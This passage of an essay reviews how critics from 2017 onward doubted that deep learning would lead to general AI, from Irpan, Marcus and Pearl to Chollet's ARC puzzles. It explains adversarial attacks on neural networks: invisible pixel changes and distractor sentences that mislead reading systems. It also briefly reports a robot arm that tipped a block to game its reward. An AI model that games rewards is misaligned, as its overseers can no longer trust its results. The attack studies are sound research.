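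He also found that older methods often did better. An ordinary search program with access to the Atari emulator beat DeepMind's network, and Boston Dynamics' walking robots used no reinforcement learning. He could find only two practical uses of deep reinforcement learning, both at Google. Some of his examples support doubt about safety rather than ability. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to lift a red block and rewarded it according to the height of the block's bottom face, but the arm learned to tip the block over instead.

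But the essay was about reinforcement learning, and Irpan was quite happy with the rest of deep learning. For an image classification problem, he would have recommended a network already trained on ImageNet and expected it to work very well. He also listed ways reinforcement learning might come to work. One was faster hardware, though he doubted it would fix everything. Another was to train a network by some other method first and use reinforcement learning only to refine it, as DeepMind had done with AlphaGo.

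Laboratories have since mostly used reinforcement learning to refine networks that were already trained. Two years after Irpan's essay, Tessler, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works*, thought that new methods had dealt with most of the problems Irpan described, and mentioned programs that learned from less data or from human preferences. By 2024, colleagues who refined language models with human preferences were telling Irpan (2024) that almost any reinforcement learning algorithm gave acceptable results if the preference data were good. Much of the trouble therefore seems to have come from starting with random weights.

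The inefficiency of reinforcement learning has been harder to fix. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, an article by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that follows AI closely, lists writing on the "inefficiency of RL for frontier models" as further reading. A model may produce thousands of words of reasoning before it gets a single signal that its answer was right or wrong, which is very little information for so much computation.

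### Reading by matching words

In 2017 the usual test of how well networks read was SQuAD, a set of about 108,000 questions on Wikipedia paragraphs, each answered by a phrase from the paragraph. The best system scored 84.7 out of 100 on a measure of how closely the words of its answers matched the right ones, and people scored 91.2, so networks seemed close to reading as well as people. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, suspected that the systems were looking for a phrase of the right type near words from the question.

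One paragraph used by Jia and Liang says that Peyton Manning, at 39, was the oldest quarterback to play in a Super Bowl, and that the previous record belonged to John Elway, who won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. Asked for the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a leading system correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added a sentence to the end of the paragraph: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The system changed its answer to "Jeff Dean". The added sentence is about a different event and gives a jersey number rather than an age, but it does contain a quarterback's name, a number in the thirties and a Bowl with a Roman numeral.

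A program produced these sentences by swapping names, numbers and some other words in the question for similar or opposite ones, making up an answer of the same type, and turning the result into a statement. Paid workers then corrected the statements. For each question, Jia and Liang counted whichever of up to five versions lowered the system's score the most. The average score of sixteen systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

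People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but mostly because the test counted the worst of several attempts, which included ordinary mistakes. Adding one sentence chosen at random is a fairer test. It lowered people's scores by 3.4 points and the sixteen systems' scores by nearly 29 on average.

The individual scores are stronger grounds for doubt than the average. The weakest neural network of the group scored 69.3 on the ordinary test and 37.8 on the altered one, and the strongest scored 81.1 and 39.4. The strongest network was therefore almost 12 points better on the ordinary test but less than two points better on the altered one. A doubter could reasonably say that the field's rising scores measured something other than understanding.

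Language models have become much better at reading since 2017, but irrelevant sentences can still lead them to wrong answers. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025), Meghana Rajeev and colleagues found that models were more than twice as likely to get a mathematics problem wrong when it included the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives. For a model that rarely makes mistakes, this is a much smaller effect than irrelevant sentences had on the reading models of 2017. Scale and better training seem to have reduced this weakness without removing it.

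### A paddle a few pixels higher

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against rows of bricks. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained a network on the standard game with A3C, then a leading reinforcement learning method. They changed the layout and tested the network without further training. They compared it with their own program, a Schema Network, which learns cause-and-effect rules about objects, such as what happens when a ball hits a brick, and plans backward from the reward.

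| Change to the game | Network given the image | Network also given object labels | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Group of bricks that reappears elsewhere | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls to keep up, no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

A person would hardly notice that the paddle had moved. Kansky and colleagues concluded that the network had learned only which button to press when the screen looked a certain way, and not that its actions move the paddle and the paddle moves the ball.

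However, Kansky and colleagues give no score for the A3C network on the standard game, so it is unclear how much of its poor performance came from the changes to the game. The network had trained on only 200,000 frames, about a ninetieth of what Rainbow needed to reach human level at Atari, and may have played poorly even before the changes. The Schema Network also had an easier task than a program that sees only pixels, because it received a list of the objects on the screen. All the authors worked for Vicarious, the company developing the Schema Network.

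Eight years later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) gave better evidence by reporting agents' scores on both the original and altered versions of several Atari games. Three agents scored between 278 and 301 on ordinary Frostbite, already far below a good human player, and between 4 and 11 after the experimenters moved the ice floes to an easier arrangement. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the agents scored between 31 and 33. When the experimenters stopped all the cars, which should make the game trivial, one agent scored 7 and the other two scored 0. The changes did not always lower scores, however, and moving the fish in a fishing game ruined one agent's score but slightly raised another's.

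The weakness Kansky and colleagues described was real, and agents trained on a single game still have it. Irpan suggested the likely remedy in 2018, which was to train on many variations so that the network can't rely on any one layout. The general models of 2026 have had far more varied training, and they can operate ordinary computer programs from what appears on the screen, which they could hardly do if they failed whenever a button was in a slightly different place.

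### Images that fool a network

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make a good image classifier give a wrong answer by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to see. An attacker calculates how each pixel affects the network's error and adjusts the pixels to increase it, whereas training adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In the most famous example, from Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, a network classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7 percent confidence, then as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence after an invisible change.

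Goodfellow and colleagues explained this by showing how tiny changes to many pixels can add up. Suppose a program calculates a score by multiplying each of 150,000 pixel values by a weight and adding the results. The pixel values range from 0 to 1, and the weights have an average size of 0.01. Changing every pixel by 0.01, in whichever direction raises the score, adds 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15 to the score, which may easily be enough to change the program's answer.

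Anh Nguyen and colleagues did the opposite in 2014 by producing patterns that look like nonsense to people but that networks confidently labelled as familiar objects. The press covered both results heavily. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reviewed the many related attacks developed by then.

Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student in San Diego, thought the reaction was overblown. In his reply on KDnuggets, *(Deep Learning's Deep Flaws)'s Deep Flaws*, he argued that nearly all machine learning has the same fault. Logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, adds up weighted features to choose between two categories. If it uses thousands of features, an attacker can change one of them drastically, and someone who looks at only a few at a time may never notice. The nonsense images didn't surprise Lipton either. Recognisable pictures are a minute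 fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels, so there are an enormous number of arrangements on which a classifier has never had to be right. He thought the findings shocked only people who had expected networks to think like humans.

Jia and Liang's later results partly support Lipton. One of their sixteen systems used logistic regression, and its score fell from 50.4 to 23.2, about the same proportional drop as the neural networks had. But Lipton also argued that an attacker would need access to the network's inner workings, which is often unrealistic. The sentences that Jia and Liang chose at random required no such access and still lowered scores a lot.

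Lipton's reply is a good answer to anyone who preferred another kind of machine learning because neural networks were easy to fool. But a weakness shared by every kind of machine learning is still a reason to doubt that any of them would lead to general AI. He was also defending classifiers against unrealistic expectations, and a general AI would have to meet very high expectations.

This weakness has persisted despite a great deal of scaling. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported in 2024 that the best classifiers correctly labeled nearly every picture in a standard set of small images, but only about 74 percent when an attacker could make small changes. They estimated that robustness would grow slowly with scale and level off at around 90 percent. They put the human limit on the same altered images at about 90 percent too, because some of the changes alter what the picture shows. Being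 easy to fool makes networks hard to trust, but it has not greatly hindered them from becoming more capable, and they have meanwhile learned to write software and prove theorems.

### Diminishing returns

In December 2017 François Chollet, the Google engineer who wrote the popular deep learning library Keras, remarked that the field had reached diminishing returns in 2016 and 2017 in areas that deep learning had transformed, such as vision and speech. His remark was an informed impression, while the other evidence in this section comes from experiments.

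Chollet's claim that progress was slowing had some merit for vision. By 2015 the error rate on ImageNet was so low that there was little room left to improve. But progress looks slow on a test that networks have nearly mastered, even if they are improving quickly at other tasks. Chollet was also speaking only of problems that deep learning had already transformed. Six months later, GPT-1 began a much larger transformation in language.

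80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* describes a similar judgement from 2024, when many people speculated that the gains from ever bigger language models were running out, just as training models to reason step by step was opening up a new source of progress. Returns on a particular method and test do diminish, but Chollet's remark gave no reason to think that the next method would come from outside deep learning.

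### How Irpan changed his forecasts

Irpan is a useful case because he knew the failures first-hand and later explained where his expectations had gone wrong. In August 2020, *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (Irpan, 2020) set out his forecasts for AI that matches or exceeds people at 95 percent or more of economically valuable work. He revised them in January 2024. He also guessed how much of the progress toward such AI would come from computing power rather than better algorithms.

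| Date of forecast | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Share due to computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2045 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% |
| 2020 | 2035 | 2045 | 2070 | 65% |
| 2024 | 2028 | 2045 | 2070 | 80% |

In 2015 he thought deep learning lacked several things, including whatever would make it general, and he wasn't convinced that more computing power would be enough to supply them. He also expected a shortage of labeled data. By one published estimate, an image classifier ten times as large needs more than 50 times as much data, all of which people would have had to label. GPT-3 later learned from unlabeled web text.

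Irpan thought he had also made a more general mistake, one that Yudkowsky had described in an essay. Researchers see how hard it is to get anything working with their current tools and assume it will stay that hard, although the tools keep improving. This criticism applies directly to Irpan's own essay, which is full of failed training runs. Yudkowsky's essay also shows that at least one prominent safety researcher had a reason to distrust the experts' doubt.

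Even in 2020, Irpan expected that getting GPT-3 to act on a user's intentions would be much harder than it sounded. In 2024 he admitted that he had overestimated how many new ideas this would take. Further training on examples of instructions and good responses was mostly enough, and a model with 1.5 billion weights that had this training outperformed one with 175 billion that did not. In 2020 he had also imagined a popular AI product whose revenue would pay for ever larger models, but judged it unlikely. He wrote in 2024 that everything he had thought unlikely had come true.

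But he kept his 50 percent date at 2045 and raised only his estimates for earlier dates, to 10 percent by 2028 and 25 percent by 2035. He reasoned that general AI would come fairly soon if scaling kept working and would take a long time if it stopped. So someone can accept that they badly underrated deep learning and still think general AI is about as likely as not to be two decades away.

### Which failures counted against general AI

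A failure in 2017 counted against reaching general AI through deep learning only if there was reason to expect larger networks to fail in the same way. The unreliable training runs don't meet that standard. They showed that reinforcement learning was immature, and Irpan himself saw no reason why it couldn't work given more time. The Breakout result was also weak evidence, because the network had seen only one layout and may have played even that one badly.

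The reading experiment was much better evidence, because it compared stronger systems with weaker ones and found that the stronger ones were hardly more robust. It should have made anyone who relied on rising test scores less confident. The Frostbite comparison gave good reason to doubt how soon deep learning would lead to general AI. A program can play a video game for 924 hours, but it can't practise surgery or run a company that way, so somebody would first have to find another source of experience. Adversarial images gave good reason to doubt that deep learning systems were safe, but rather weak reason to doubt their ability.

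Nearly all these systems were trained on one task, most of them from random weights. The experiments therefore couldn't show how a network would perform if it had first been trained on a broad range of material, and few such networks existed before 2018. The evidence justified saying that networks trained in this way would not become generally intelligent, but it didn't justify extending that conclusion to all neural networks.

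At least one reader drew that distinction at the time. The March 2018 blog post *Deep learning - deeper flaws?* summarises Irpan's essay and criticisms by Marcus and others. Its author thought several of the objections were "quite a long way from being overcome", but was fairly confident that the next breakthroughs in AI would come from some kind of neural network.

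## Arguments that deep learning lacked something essential

Several critics argued that the failures of neural networks all came from deep learning's lack of some ability that more data or more units would not supply. If such an argument holds for every neural network, and not only for those that existed at the time, it is a much better reason for doubt than any test score.

### Between the examples and beyond them

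Gary Marcus made the broadest case in January 2018, in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*. His case rested on the view that neural networks could interpolate, or answer new cases that fall between familiar ones, but could not extrapolate to cases that lie beyond them. For example, someone who knows the temperature at noon and at two o'clock can interpolate fairly safely to one o'clock, but can't safely extrapolate to midnight.

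Marcus's simplest example was from 1997, when he trained small networks to copy a number. Each network received the number in binary digits, so 7 switched on the inputs for 4, 2 and 1. He trained the networks only on even numbers. They then copied other even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one, even with more units and layers. Given 15, for instance, they answered 14.

This happened because training changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. Even numbers never switch on the input for the last digit, so the weights from that input never moved from their random starting values. Meanwhile, the network learned to keep the output for that digit off. A person would see from the examples that the rule was "copy", but nothing led the network to treat the last digit like the others.

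A network that used the same weights for every digit would have passed the test, because it could have learned from the other digits how to copy ones and zeros. Convolutional networks share weights this way across an image, and transformers share them across the words of a text. Marcus accepted that convolution solved the problem for objects that appear in different parts of a picture, but he saw no general solution.

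He listed ten concerns and traced many of them to this one. Deep learning needed enormous amounts of data, transferred badly to slightly different tasks, had no natural way to represent phrases inside phrases, and struggled to infer what a text left unstated. Nobody could see how a network reached its answers, and building in knowledge that people already had, such as Newton's laws, was hard. Deep learning didn't distinguish causes from correlations, and it worked best in a world that stayed the same. Its answers were often good but never fully trustworthy, and engineers found it hard to build reliable systems with it. His evidence included the reading and Atari experiments.

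Nine of Marcus's ten headings include the words "thus far". He didn't want anyone to abandon deep learning, but concluded that other techniques must supplement it to reach general AI. He compared it to a power screwdriver in a toolbox that also needs hammers and pliers. This is much weaker than saying that deep learning would fail. Tsimenidis (2020), in *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*, made the stronger claim while discussing Marcus's essay. He called the networks' failure to extrapolate "absolute" and thought that in an open-ended world more data would only widen the range in which they interpolate.

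But a network that never extrapolated could still do most of people's work if the range of its training data included most of what they ask for. Marcus granted that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique. His argument therefore depended on how much data a network could get, and in January 2018 nobody had trained a large network on a substantial share of what people have written.

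The distinction is also hard to make precise. Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun argued in 2021 that when each example consists of more than about a hundred numbers, a new example almost never lies geometrically between the old ones. A photograph consists of many thousands of numbers, so in that sense a working image classifier extrapolates nearly every time. Marcus must have meant something looser, roughly a kind of variation absent from the training examples, so whether a case counts as "beyond" the examples depends on what the network was trained on.

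Marcus argued that deep learning lacked a mechanism for learning from a definition in words. As an example, he defined a "schmister" as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21, and pointed out that any reader could say at once whether they had one. In 2020 OpenAI gave GPT-3 definitions of made-up words and asked it to use them, and it mostly wrote sensible sentences. It could do this even though it had only learned to predict text and nobody had added a mechanism for definitions.

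Marcus had considered this kind of learning, which needs no human labels, because Hinton and LeCun both recommended it. He called it useful but did not think it brought deep learning closer to open-ended inference. Five months later, OpenAI released GPT-1. Underestimating this kind of learning was his clearest mistake, though many people who knew the networks better than he did made it too.

Marcus has since published lists of errors that language models make. Scott Alexander, in *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling*, replied that later models soon got most of the listed examples right. Marcus accepted that later models were more likely to get any given example right, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. Both may be right, but if errors keep getting rarer as networks grow, the underlying problem is a stronger reason to check a network's work than to expect scaling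 to stop helping.

### Combining familiar parts

In an older version of the argument, from 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn observed that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. If the mind builds thoughts out of parts by rule, this is expected, because the same parts and rule produce both thoughts. But a neural network could represent each thought with a separate unit, and nothing would guarantee that a network with one unit also had the other.

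Fodor and Pylyshyn didn't deny that a network could combine parts by rule, but they argued that such a network would merely be one way of building a rule-following machine, just as different chips can run the same program. Their conclusion was about how to explain the human mind and left open whether anyone could build general AI from neural networks. The psychologist Steven Pinker has also distinguished between these two questions, noting that an artificial system can match or exceed a natural one while working differently, as an airplane does.

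Lake and Baroni tested the argument experimentally in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). They used a miniature language called SCAN, with 13 words and 20,910 possible commands, each of which translates into a sequence of actions. In the command "jump opposite left after walk around left", "walk around left" means turning left and walking, four times in a row, and "jump opposite left" means turning left twice and then jumping. The walking comes first, and the full translation has eleven actions.

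Recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, were then the leading design for machine translation. Lake and Baroni trained 180 variants and tested each on commands it hadn't seen.

| New commands in the test | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need more actions than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", which training showed only alone | 90.3% |
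| Combinations with "jump", which training showed only alone | 1.2% |

"Turn left" was easier for the networks than "jump" because left turns also appeared in the translations of many other commands, while the jumping action appeared only in the translation of "jump". The networks could learn to combine "jump" with other words, but only if the training data included examples of such combinations. With eight different combinations in the training data, the best network got 38 percent of the others right, and with 32 it got 88 percent. One network correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left", a mistake that someone who knew the rules would be unlikely to make.

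The same weakness appeared in translation from English to French. Lake and Baroni added 1,000 copies of the sentence "I am daxy", which contains a made-up adjective, to the training data. They then tested the network on eight new sentences containing "daxy", such as "you are daxy", and it translated only one correctly. It translated all eight correctly when "daxy" was replaced with "tired", which appeared in 80 different constructions in the training data.

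These results fit what Fodor and Pylyshyn had suspected, but the networks were small and, like the one that played Frostbite, had been trained from scratch. Lake and Baroni admitted that the test might be too opaque, because the networks had almost no evidence that "jump" was the same kind of word as "walk". A year later, in *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) found that SCAN did not always test the kind of generalization it was meant to test. Networks that did well on it did not necessarily do well on the reverse task, turning actions into commands.

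Results improved in stages. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports that recurrent networks scored 12.5 percent on the "jump" test, and still treats this as utter failure. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that convolutional networks did better, but that their errors had no systematic pattern, so they hadn't fully mastered any of the rules.

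In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google used a relative of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on code to score at least 99 percent on every SCAN test, including the one with longer commands. They showed it just 14 examples and had it split each command into simpler ones and solve those in turn. It wrote repeated actions in a programming shorthand, which an ordinary program then expanded. A year later Lake and Baroni tried a remedy they had suggested in 2017, training a network on many small languages that gave the same words different meanings. An ordinary transformer trained this way got fewer than 1 percent of the "jump" combinations wrong, but it failed on all the longer commands.

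The "jump" failure therefore came from the networks' training, and a reader in 2018 could have suspected this from the effect of adding a few examples. The problem with longer commands was harder to fix, but Zhou and colleagues overcame it by letting the network write down intermediate steps.

GPT-2 had already changed what at least one admirer of Marcus, an AI researcher who blogs about language models, thought about whether deep learning lacked something essential. The researcher had read Marcus's 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* as a teenager. It surveyed 21 neural networks that other researchers had built to form English past tenses. Marcus found that the networks closest to applying a rule to any verb did best, and concluded that a network can follow rules if it has the right design. By September 2019, however, he was writing that deep learning had no direct way to build the meaning of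 a sentence from its parts.

Around the start of 2020, the blogger used Marcus's own book to argue against him. GPT-2 wrote long sentences with correctly nested clauses, so either it was combining parts by rule, even though nothing in its design looks like a rule, or a machine can write well without such rules. The blogger thought either possibility should have fascinated people who study language, and that Marcus was dismissing the best evidence they had ever had.

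About a year later, the blogger withdrew the part of the essay that credited GPT-2's success to the transformer's special design, as the book would suggest. OpenAI's scaling research had since made it more plausible that older recurrent networks would do much the same with far more data and computation. The blogger also admitted exaggerating how closely transformers resembled the carefully designed networks that Marcus wanted. Both changes of mind relied on results that didn't exist before 2019.

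### Cause and effect

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his mathematics of causation, published the most formal of these arguments in January 2018. He sorted questions into three levels: what people see, what would happen if they did something, and what would have happened if they had acted differently. He claimed that information from one level can't answer questions on a higher one without further assumptions.

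Suppose doctors give a medicine mostly to their sickest patients, and the hospital's records look like this:

| | Took the medicine | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 40 of 80 recovered | 8 of 20 recovered |
| Mildly ill | 18 of 20 recovered | 64 of 80 recovered |
| All patients | 58 of 100 recovered | 72 of 100 recovered |

At the level of seeing, 58% of patients who took the medicine recovered, compared with 72% of those who didn't. A program that predicts recovery from the bottom row would correctly predict a lower recovery rate for patients who took it. The level of doing concerns how many patients would recover if doctors gave the medicine to everyone, which Pearl writes as P(recovery | do(medicine)). Half the patients are severely ill, so the recovery rate would be ½ × 50% + ½ × 90% = 70%. If nobody took it, the rate would be ½ × 40% + ½ × 80% = 60%. So the medicine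 helps, provided that nothing except severity affected both who took it and who recovered, which the records alone can't confirm.

The highest level concerns individual cases, such as whether a severely ill woman who took the medicine and recovered would have recovered without it. Even a perfect experiment would not answer this. It might show that 50 percent of such patients recover with the medicine and 40 percent without it. If the medicine never harms anyone, 40 of every 50 patients who recover with it would have recovered anyway, so the chance for her is 80 percent. But the experiment would give the same results if the medicine cured 50 of every hundred patients and prevented a different 40 from recovering, and then the chance would be zero.

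The limit in Pearl's mathematics applies to any learner, human or machine, that only observes, so it is not specific to neural networks. A network can get past the first level of Pearl's hierarchy if it acts and observes the results, as it does in reinforcement learning. In January 2019 Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network that chose informative interventions in small simulated systems and used the results to earn rewards.

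Language models overcome it in another way, because their training text includes reports of experiments and explanations of why things happen. Pearl himself noted in a 2023 interview that the people who wrote this text already have causal models of the world. His argument was a strong objection to a network trained on hospital records alone, but a much weaker one to a network also trained on medical journals.

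Tests of language models in 2023 gave mixed results. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 could say which of two related things causes the other, such as altitude and temperature, for 97 percent of pairs. Zhijing Jin and colleagues gave models lists of correlations between variables with names like A and B, and asked what these implied about causes. Seventeen models did little better than guessing, and those that improved with further training got worse again when the researchers renamed the variables. These models knew many facts about causes but reasoned poorly about unfamiliar ones. Since then, models have proved much harder results in formal mathematics, so Pearl's calculations are unlikely to be the main obstacle now. People also find it difficult to judge which assumptions hold in a real hospital.

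Pearl argued in *The Book of Why* (2018) that deep learning had produced machines with "truly impressive abilities but no intelligence". Afifi-Sabet (November 2026) still presented the sentence in *QOTD* as marking the central division in AI.

### Knowledge before learning

In 2016, Lake, Ullman and colleagues thought that neural networks lacked basic knowledge that people have from infancy. Babies a few months old expect objects to go on existing when hidden and not to pass through one another, and they treat people as having goals. Lake and colleagues called this knowledge "start-up software" and argued that machines would need something similar.

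They could point to a program that Lake had published with two colleagues in 2015. After seeing one example of an unfamiliar handwritten character, it picked out another example of it from 20 characters. The program was wrong 3.3 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 percent for people and 8 and 13.5 percent for the two convolutional networks tested. But its designers had built in the knowledge that people write characters with pen strokes, and it had learned from recordings of people drawing. That helps with little besides handwriting, so a designer would have to do similar work for every new subject.

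In a 2020 experiment, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google found that such knowledge helped image networks only when training data was limited. They compared convolutional networks, which have a built-in assumption that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, with transformers, which mostly have to learn this. The transformers did a few percentage points worse after training on about a million ImageNet photographs, but better after training on Google's collection of 300 million images. In 2016 it was reasonable to expect data to stay scarce for most tasks, and it is still scarce for robots.

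Even a baby's sense of how objects move may not have to be present before learning begins. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues, including LeCun, trained a network to predict hidden parts of ordinary videos, with no physics built in. They then showed it pairs of clips, one physically impossible. On one standard test the network's predictions were almost always less accurate for the impossible clip, though on others it did only somewhat better than chance at telling the clips apart.

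LeCun still expects machines to learn how the world works by watching it, not from text. At a robot learning conference in November 2026, he told researchers to give up four lines of work and not to concentrate on language models, according to 网易's *LeCun：AI 研究者应放弃四条技术路线，别把重点放在 LLM 上* (2026). In earlier talks, the four were generative models, probabilistic models, contrastive learning (training a network to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones) and reinforcement learning. His alternative, as in 2018, is another kind of neural network.

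### Programs and puzzles

In 2017, François Chollet argued that the mathematics of neural networks limited what they could learn. He described a network as a chain of smooth transformations, each of which bends and stretches its input a little. This works well for labeling photographs, because a slightly different picture usually deserves the same label, but much less well for sorting a list of numbers, which takes exact steps, and more of them for a longer list. Chollet thought that most useful programs either couldn't be expressed as a smooth transformation or wouldn't be found by training even if they could. He expected future systems to assemble programs from ordinary code, with loops and conditions, and to use neural networks for perception and for guessing which programs to try.

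This was a good description of a network that passes its input once through a fixed number of layers. But a network can also take its own output as input and continue for as many steps as a problem needs. Recurrent networks could do this in 2017, and mathematicians had proved in the 1990s that an idealized one can carry out any computation. But the proof didn't resolve Chollet's doubt about training, and the results on longer SCAN commands that autumn supported him.

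In 2019 Chollet published a test of the ability he thought was missing. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 solved none of them. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with far more computation. Chollet called this a surprising and important advance. He suspected that o3 was searching through possible chains of reasoning, much as he had wanted systems to search through programs. In 2025 he co-founded Ndea, a company meant to combine deep learning with program search.

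The prize's organisers made harder versions, and scores on these have also risen quickly. Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (December 2026) that the winning entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24.03 percent in 2025 and 91.25 percent in 2026. Faisal credits the gains to symbolic reasoning, which manipulates explicit symbols by rule, and to systems that adapt to each puzzle during the test. ARC-AGI-3 puts the solver into small interactive worlds without telling it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent in September, using standard software that lets a model keep notes as it works.

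Programs without a neural network can also solve some of these puzzles. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes one that scored 13.33 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural system that had won in 2025, it scored 31.53 percent on the contest's own puzzles, better than either alone. Chollet was therefore right that program search could add something to the networks of 2025, but he underestimated the networks' role, which included much of the reasoning as well as perception.

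### Whether today's systems are the hybrids Marcus wanted

Marcus now says that events have proved him right. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), he discussed Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing software, after its source code had leaked. He described a central file of 3,167 lines, full of if-then rules nested up to twelve deep, as classical symbolic AI. In his view, Claude Code is better than earlier tools because it joins such rules to a neural network, not because of scaling. He says the same of any system in which a language model runs code.

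The idea behind this is the one he had in 2018. As he put it in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, neural networks are good at learning but weak at generalization, and symbolic systems are the reverse, so each should make up for what the other lacks. Some people on programmers' forums accuse him of calling language models the wrong approach for years and then retreating to a claim nobody disputes. This is at least partly unfair, since the 2018 essay has a section calling for hybrids and says plainly that deep learning should stay.

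He can also cite *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin 2026), which reported that GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7 percent to 99.9 percent when the model ran inside OpenAI's own harness, the ordinary code that passes information to a model and carries out its decisions. The model was the same both times, so the 37-point difference came from the harness. The title still overstates the harness's role, because the same harness around a much weaker model would presumably have achieved very little.

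The if-then rules in Claude Code are weaker evidence. Nearly every program contains such rules, including web browsers and payroll systems, and their presence doesn't show where the ability comes from. A better test is what each part does. In 2018 Marcus wanted deep learning to handle perception and symbolic systems to handle "inference and abstraction". In Claude Code, the neural network does most of the inference and abstraction. It works out what the user wants, makes a plan and writes the program, which the computer then runs exactly as written.

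The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, shows why the two sides keep missing each other's point. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus recalls a 2025 paper from Apple which found that language models solved the puzzle with few disks but failed with more. The failure resembles the one on long SCAN commands, since the shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks. But language models can write a program of a few lines that solves the puzzle for any number of disks. Marcus would credit the success to the program, while his opponents would credit the model that wrote it and add that most people would also make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves.

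The best evidence that neural networks don't need a separate symbolic system to reason comes from mathematics. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems require advanced inference, and the models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without a proof checker or any other outside tool.

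The results of 2026 are harder to interpret, because many of the proofs used Lean. When OpenAI released a large set of them in October, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that the company had said almost nothing about its method. He wrote that the system might be a real step toward general AI, or just a clever use of Lean in a field where a computer can check every answer. It is fair to ask how far the ability extends, since nobody can check a business plan or a diagnosis in the same way. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, still consider hybrids the most promising route to systems that reason reliably.

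If running code and checking proofs makes a system a hybrid, Marcus was right that deep learning would need a supplement. But computers could already do both in 2018. No computer could decide which program to write or which proof to try across almost all subjects until neural networks supplied that ability.

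## What safety researchers said about deep learning

By 2018, safety researchers who doubted deep learning could have cited Marcus, Pearl and many failed experiments, and a few did. But the best-known safety researchers had formed their views years earlier and mostly gave other reasons for them in public.

### Yudkowsky's posts of 2008

Late in 2008 Yudkowsky wrote several blog posts that people still quote as proof that he dismissed neural networks.

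On November 17 he criticized people for telling the history of AI as a contest between logic and neural networks, in which every failure of logic counted as a victory for networks. He argued that there are countless ways to write a program, and that the failure of one doesn't show which of the others will work.

He was fairly polite about the networks themselves, and much harsher about traditional logic-based AI, which he thought would never produce general intelligence, even on a computer the size of the moon. He wrote that backpropagation worked well on a wide class of problems, and he considered a network easier to analyse than a logic program in which the people who type in the facts do the real thinking. He admired a robot that learned to run in about a minute, controlled by some twenty artificial neurons that its builders understood one by one. He thought the networks' failure to produce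 general AI in thirty years proved nothing by itself.

Under the post, however, Yudkowsky told a commenter that he was "no fan of neurons", and his other writing from that year explains why. Admirers of neural networks expected them to become intelligent because they resemble the brain. Yudkowsky replied that a trained network resembles a brain about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. He suggested that brains might work well because of everything natural selection has put into their design, rather than because they are made of neurons.

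Yudkowsky's *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (December 2008) lists five plans for building AI without understanding intelligence, including running the most advanced neural network algorithms on very powerful computers. He conceded that two of the five, copying a human brain and re-running evolution, would eventually work given enough resources. He compared AI researchers who couldn't explain why their method should produce intelligence to alchemists, who knew a great deal about acids but had no reason to expect gold from any of their recipes. He also mocked an acquaintance who insisted that AI would cost a quadrillion dollars and would arrive as soon as somebody spent the money.

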